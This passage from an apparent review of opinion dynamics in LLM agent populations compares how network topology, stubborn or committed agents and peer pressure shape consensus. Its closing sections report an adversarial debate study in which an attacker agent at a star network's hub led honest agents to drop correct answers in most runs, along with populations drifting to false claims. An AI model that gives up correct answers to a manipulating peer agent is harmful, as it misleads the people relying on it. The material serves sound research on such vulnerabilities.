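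Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents "disperse and fragment the population", but the definition of consensus may account for part of this result. A run counts as consensus if the standard deviation of the final opinions is below 0.12, and the paper does not specify whether the stubborn agents are included. If they are, and the other nine tenths of the population agree perfectly on an opinion m, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − m). With m = 0.45, for example, it is 0.15, so the run fails the test despite that agreement. The same would happen for any m at or below 0.55.

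The differences between the models partly fit this explanation. Simulated groups of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 agents usually end up confident in both true claims and myths, so their opinions are close to those of the committed agents, and their consensus rates fell least. Qwen2.5 3B groups tend to become less confident in any claim, and their consensus rate fell sharply.

It does not seem to explain the result for Llama. A quarter of the runs concerned a true claim, that water expands when it freezes, and Llama groups stay confident in true claims. Committed agents at 0.95 should therefore add little to the spread in those runs, yet no Llama run reached consensus. Chance encounters may have scattered the ordinary agents' opinions, since only about a tenth of them have just read a committed neighbour in any round. Reporting the spread among the ordinary agents alone would show whether they disagreed.

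## What the communication network changes

The communication network can affect whether a group agrees, how quickly it agrees and which opinion it settles on. Two papers from October 2026 seem to contradict each other on its importance, but they can both be right because they address different questions. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar analysed where a group's average opinion ends up. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose between two words, and found that the network affected speed, agreement and sometimes the outcome.

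### Ten agents on three networks

Suppose ten agents follow DeGroot averaging. Each gives its own opinion a weight of 1/2 and splits the rest equally among its neighbours. On a complete network every agent has nine neighbours, and on a ring each has two. On a star, nine outer agents read only a central hub, and the hub reads all of them. In the last column of the table, one agent (the hub, on the star) starts at 0.9 and the other nine at 0.3.

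| Network | Messages read per round | Algebraic connectivity | Second eigenvalue ρ | Rounds to halve disagreement | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Ring | 20 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 6.9 | 0.36 |
| Star | 18 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

All three groups, connected as a ring, a star and a complete network, eventually agree because every agent's opinion can reach every other agent. Agreement is slow on the ring because opinions travel only one link per round, and it gets much slower as the ring grows. With 100 agents, disagreement takes about 700 rounds to halve on a ring, compared with about one round on a complete network or a star. Of the three groups, the star also needs the fewest messages to halve disagreement. Its agents read 18, compared with about 77 in the complete network and about 138 in the ring.

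Agents on the complete network and the ring converge to the same opinion, the starting mean of 0.36, but at very different speeds. On both networks, the weights that each agent receives, including its own, sum to one, so averaging leaves the mean unchanged. On the star, the hub receives a weight of 1/2 from itself and 1/2 from each of the nine other agents, for a total of 5. The hub's starting opinion therefore has a weight of 1/2 in the final opinion, while each outer agent's has a weight of 1/18.

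Algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, measures how well connected a network is. A higher value usually means faster agreement, unlike a higher ρ, which means slower agreement. Algebraic connectivity ignores the trust weights, so it predicts the speed of agreement only roughly. For example, the star's value is a tenth of the complete network's, yet disagreement halves almost as fast in the star.

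The real debates of Yazici and colleagues support the theory's predictions about speed but not those about the end point.

In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, the group's expected average belief in the right answer also stays constant when identical agents communicate in a ring. Individual agents' expected beliefs can still change, as they can on a line.

### Open hubs and stubborn hubs

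Abedini and colleagues derived convergence rates for agents that differ in how much weight they give their own opinions, assuming that no agent has an anchor. On a star network where the hub gives weight α_c to its own latest opinion and each outer agent gives weight α_l to its own, the hub's distance from the final consensus is multiplied by at most |α_c + α_l − 1| each round.

In the ten-agent example this factor is zero, so the hub reaches its final opinion after one round. The outer agents take longer, because the gap between any two of them is multiplied by α_l each round. The larger of the two factors determines how fast the whole group agrees.

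| Hub's self-weight | Outer agents' self-weight | Slowest factor | Hub's share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

When all the agents are very open, as in the second row, the star network is slow to reach agreement because the hub and the outer agents nearly swap opinions every round. On a complete network where every agent gives its own opinion the same weight α and moves toward the same group average, disagreement is multiplied by α each round. With α = 0.1, the group would agree almost at once.

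Abedini and colleagues conclude that a star converges much faster when either the hub or the outer agents are notably more open than the other side. This is true of the hub's opinion, but the outer agents can remain apart for a long time, as the last row shows. In the third row, the agents do agree quickly, but one agent supplies nine tenths of the result.

### Ten thousand simulated agents

In each of Dhayalkar's simulations, 10,000 agents follow the measured update rules for 30 rounds. He used 27 networks of three types, which were small-world networks, networks with random links, and networks in which a few agents have very many links. He combined each network with three starting means, five shares of committed agents and four claims, which gave 1,620 runs per model.

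The network's algebraic connectivity and average number of links explained none of the variation in the final mean opinion beyond what the starting mean and the share of committed agents explained. Those two starting conditions together explained between almost none and 23% of the variation, depending on the model. Much of the rest probably came from the claims, since several models drift up on true claims and down on false ones.

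DeGroot averaging would also have predicted little or no effect of connectivity on the final mean. With symmetric weights, the mean stays where it started on any network. On a network with hubs, well-connected agents have more influence on the final mean, but in a group of 10,000 this barely changes it if their starting opinions resemble everyone else's. In the theory, connectivity affects how quickly agents agree, which Dhayalkar did not analyse. In his simulations, each agent also read only one neighbour per round, so a denser network did not give agents more to read.

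Some of his networks had an algebraic connectivity of zero, which means that at least one agent had no path to the rest. A single isolated agent is enough to make the connectivity zero, but it hardly affects the average of 10,000 opinions. Algebraic connectivity would therefore predict the mean poorly even if the other agents followed DeGroot averaging exactly.

The final mean's dependence on the starting mean is better evidence against averaging. Under averaging, a population that starts 0.1 higher also finishes 0.1 higher, a slope of one. Dhayalkar found slopes of practically zero for the two smallest Qwen models, 0.02 for Llama, and 0.17 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5 7B, the two Gemma models and Mistral. Only Qwen2.5 3B behaved much as averaging predicts. Populations of Qwen2.5 7B ended up believing false claims in 83% of runs, and populations of Gemma 3 did so in 88%.

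A shared bias explains why the network has so little effect on such groups. Without anchoring, the bias leaves even the hub of a star with no lasting influence. But the measured rules are not linear, so the theory does not guarantee that the network has no effect on these models, and its lack of effect is an empirical finding.

In the real groups of 12 agents, average final belief in false claims differed by at most 0.11 between networks using the same model, but by up to 0.82 between models. Each average for a model on a given network covers only ten groups, so part of the 0.11 may be due to chance.

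These averages could also hide a hub's strong influence. If the hub's initial opinion is high in some runs and low in others, it pulls the groups in opposite directions and the effects cancel. An experimenter could test for this by giving an unusual opinion to the hub of a star network in some runs and the same opinion to an outer agent in others, then comparing the results.

### Choosing between two words

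Passaro and colleagues studied a different task, the naming game. Two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. No agent has an incentive to make the whole population agree. Each remembers its last five meetings, including the words it said and heard.

There are 1,365 possible memories, including empty and partly filled ones. An earlier study had recorded how likely a model is to say each word given each memory, so the researchers could simulate large populations without calling the model every time. They used these probability tables for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with 11 word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short". Populations had 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 agents, and each round had as many meetings as agents. The researchers considered a population to have agreed when more than 98% of recent meetings produced a match.

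For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, denser networks generally agreed faster. With 10,000 QwQ agents, a random network with four links per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as a fully connected one, depending on the word pair. With 16 links per agent it took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. Adding links also has diminishing returns in DeGroot averaging. If agents give their own opinion a weight of 1/2, disagreement on a large random network of this kind takes about 10 times as long to halve with four links per agent as it does on a fully connected network, 2.3 times as long with 16 and 1.2 times with 256. Llama did not follow the pattern, and for three of its word pairs denser networks agreed more slowly.

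Large, fully connected Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old", and both words stayed in use for the full 100,000 rounds. The table shows how often populations on each network agreed on one of these words, with the median number of rounds in brackets.

| Network | Average links per agent | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All others | Never | Never | Never |
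| Random links, with large hubs | 8.6 | 7% of runs (594) | Never | Never |
| Random links, fairly even numbers | 4.8 | Always (108) | Always (194) | Always (267) |
| Random links, exactly four each | 4 | Always (64) | Always (77) | Always (79) |

Sparse networks did not help with every difficult pair. Llama populations choosing between "more" and "less" also failed to agree when fully connected. When each agent had four links, populations of 1,000 agreed in only 10% of runs, and the larger ones never did.

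In small populations, full connection delayed agreement but didn't prevent it. With 200 agents, the "young" and "old" populations took an average of 2,160 rounds to agree when fully connected and 51 when each agent had four links. For "more" and "less", the averages were about 188,700 and 87 rounds. Adding links therefore slowed agreement, whereas under averaging it speeds agreement up.

### Why lasting neighbours matter

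To find the cause, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every meeting, so each agent kept its number of links but not its partners. No run then reached agreement on either difficult pair in either of the two networks with more evenly spread links. Runs with a third pair, "African" and "white", still reached agreement, so reshuffling alone does not prevent it. The Llama populations needed to keep the same neighbours to agree on "young" or "old".

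Small neighbourhoods make local agreement more likely. If two words are equally common and neighbours choose independently, four neighbours all prefer the same word one time in eight. For 20 neighbours, the chance is about two in a million. When the same few agents keep meeting, they can reinforce a chance agreement and pass it on. In a fully connected population, an agent's next partner is almost always one it hasn't met, and that partner is equally likely to use either word.

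This affects the whole group only because an agent's chance of saying a word is not proportional to that word's share of its memory. Suppose agents say "young" 40% of the time when their memories contain both words equally, but always repeat a word if it is the only one they remember. If every agent's memory is evenly split, 40% of the words in the next round are "young". If half the agents remember only "young" and the other half only "old", the figure is 50%, even though the two words are equally common in memory in both cases. With symmetric averaging, by contrast, the next mean opinion depends only on the current mean, however the opinions are distributed over the network.

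The network can change which word wins, but this was rare. For 42 combinations of model and word pair, populations reached agreement in every run on every network. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In fully connected populations, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more. When every agent had four links, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. In the other exception, "tall" almost always won in fully connected populations, and "short" almost always won when every agent had four links.

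Agreement is usually slower when agents keep the same neighbours, because local groups settle on words that conflict with those used elsewhere. On the network with large hubs, reshuffling neighbours shortened the time to agreement in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, left it unchanged in eight and lengthened it in three. The typical reduction was 14%, but 45% for the ten slowest combinations.

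Changing neighbours may also help in ordinary debates. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) compared a complete network, a ring, a small-world network and a random network with new links in every round. The changing network was the most accurate and used the least communication on several tasks. The small-world network was almost as accurate as the best alternatives and used slightly more communication. However, accuracy is not the same as agreement, and the comparison does not separate the effect of changing the links from that of their number and arrangement.

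### A minority that holds out

Local differences also matter when agents respond sharply to the size of a majority. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) placed 100 Gemini 1.5 Flash agents on ten networks. They asked whether the agents' feelings toward green energy were positive because of its financial benefits. Each agent saw its previous answer and the percentage of its neighbours that disagreed, then answered "Yes" or "No". At the start, 80% of the agents, chosen at random, held one answer and the other 20% held the opposite.

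When the minority said "Yes", all ten networks reached unanimity in every run, after about four to five rounds. When the minority said "No", the network made a large difference:

| Network | Runs reaching unanimity within 25 rounds |
|---|---|
| Lattice, with links only to nearby agents | 100%, after 4.8 rounds on average |
| Maximum average betweenness (many agents lie on the routes between others) | 50%, after more than 14 rounds |
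| Maximum betweenness of a single agent | 40%, after more than 14 rounds |
| Maximum clustering (neighbours mostly read one another) | 0% |
| Complete | 0% |

The complete network, which reaches agreement fastest when agents with equal self-weights average their opinions, thus never reached unanimity, while the lattice reached it faster than any other network. Separate tests of single agents suggest why. Agents that had said "Yes" to this question switched half the time when 55% of their peers disagreed, but agents that had said "No" switched that often only when 95% disagreed. On a complete network, each agent in the minority sees 80 of its 99 peers (81%) disagree, which is enough to convert a "Yes" minority but not most of a "No" minority.

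On a sparser network, the percentage of disagreement varies from agent to agent. If a "No" agent has 19 neighbours, the chance that at least 18 of them say "Yes" is about 7%. One or two of the 20 "No" agents may therefore switch early, which increases the pressure on the others near them. Strong clustering can stop this, because the members of a cluster read nearly the same people. In a cluster of 20 with four "No" agents, each of the four sees 84% disagreement, and none is under much more pressure than the others.

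This explanation fits the results, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test it separately, and they ran each setting only ten times. Unanimity is also a demanding measure, since a run with one holdout counts the same as a run with 20. The thresholds for switching also differ between language models. GPT-4o mini often switched when only 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed, so a network that protects a minority of Gemini agents might not protect a minority of GPT agents. Sparse networks can behave differently even without discrete choices, since they also change the thresholds for agreement in bounded-confidence models.

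### Who occupies the hub

The network's effect is clearest when some agents never change their minds, because their positions determine how many others they reach. Passaro and colleagues started populations of 10,000 agents in agreement on one word of a pair and added committed agents that always used the other. They found the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median of that share over models, word pairs and both directions of change.

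| Position of committed agents | Share needed, network with large hubs | Share needed, network with fairly even links |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Most of the difference between positions seems to come from how often committed agents take part in meetings. The program chose a random link for each meeting, so an agent with ten times as many links met others ten times as often. On the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, while the average was 8.6, so they accounted for about 16% of all participation in meetings. A random 16% of agents has the same share, and the 34.9% with the fewest links have about 17%. In all three cases, the population changed its word when committed agents accounted for about a sixth of participation.

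Such a threshold does not exist in DeGroot averaging, where any committed agent eventually converts every agent that can hear it. The threshold also differs greatly between models. When committed agents were placed at random, they had to make up 26% of a fully connected Phi-4 population to replace an established word with the one that fully connected populations prefer, but only 10% when each agent had four links. The harder change, to the less preferred word, took 17% for GPT-4o when fully connected and 12% with four links each, while for Llama it took 24% and 31%. A test on a fully connected population can therefore overstate or understate how well a sparse one would resist committed agents.

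Dhayalkar's committed agents, by contrast, barely moved the average opinion, but he did not compare committed agents at hubs with committed agents elsewhere.

Abedini and colleagues made that comparison in real debates among six agents, one of which defended a wrong answer. They measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker. Averaged over six language models, two tasks and several personalities, the rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% on a complete network and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star.

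The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives the same order. Suppose each honest agent's final opinion depends half on its own anchor and half on its peers, and that agents divide their attention equally among those they read. In a group of six, the attacker supplies 58% of the group's final average from the hub, 31% on a complete network and 23% from an outer position. As the group grows, the attacker's share falls toward zero on a complete network or at an outer position, but stays above one half at the hub. These shares are not predicted error rates, because an agent switches answers only when another option becomes its favourite.
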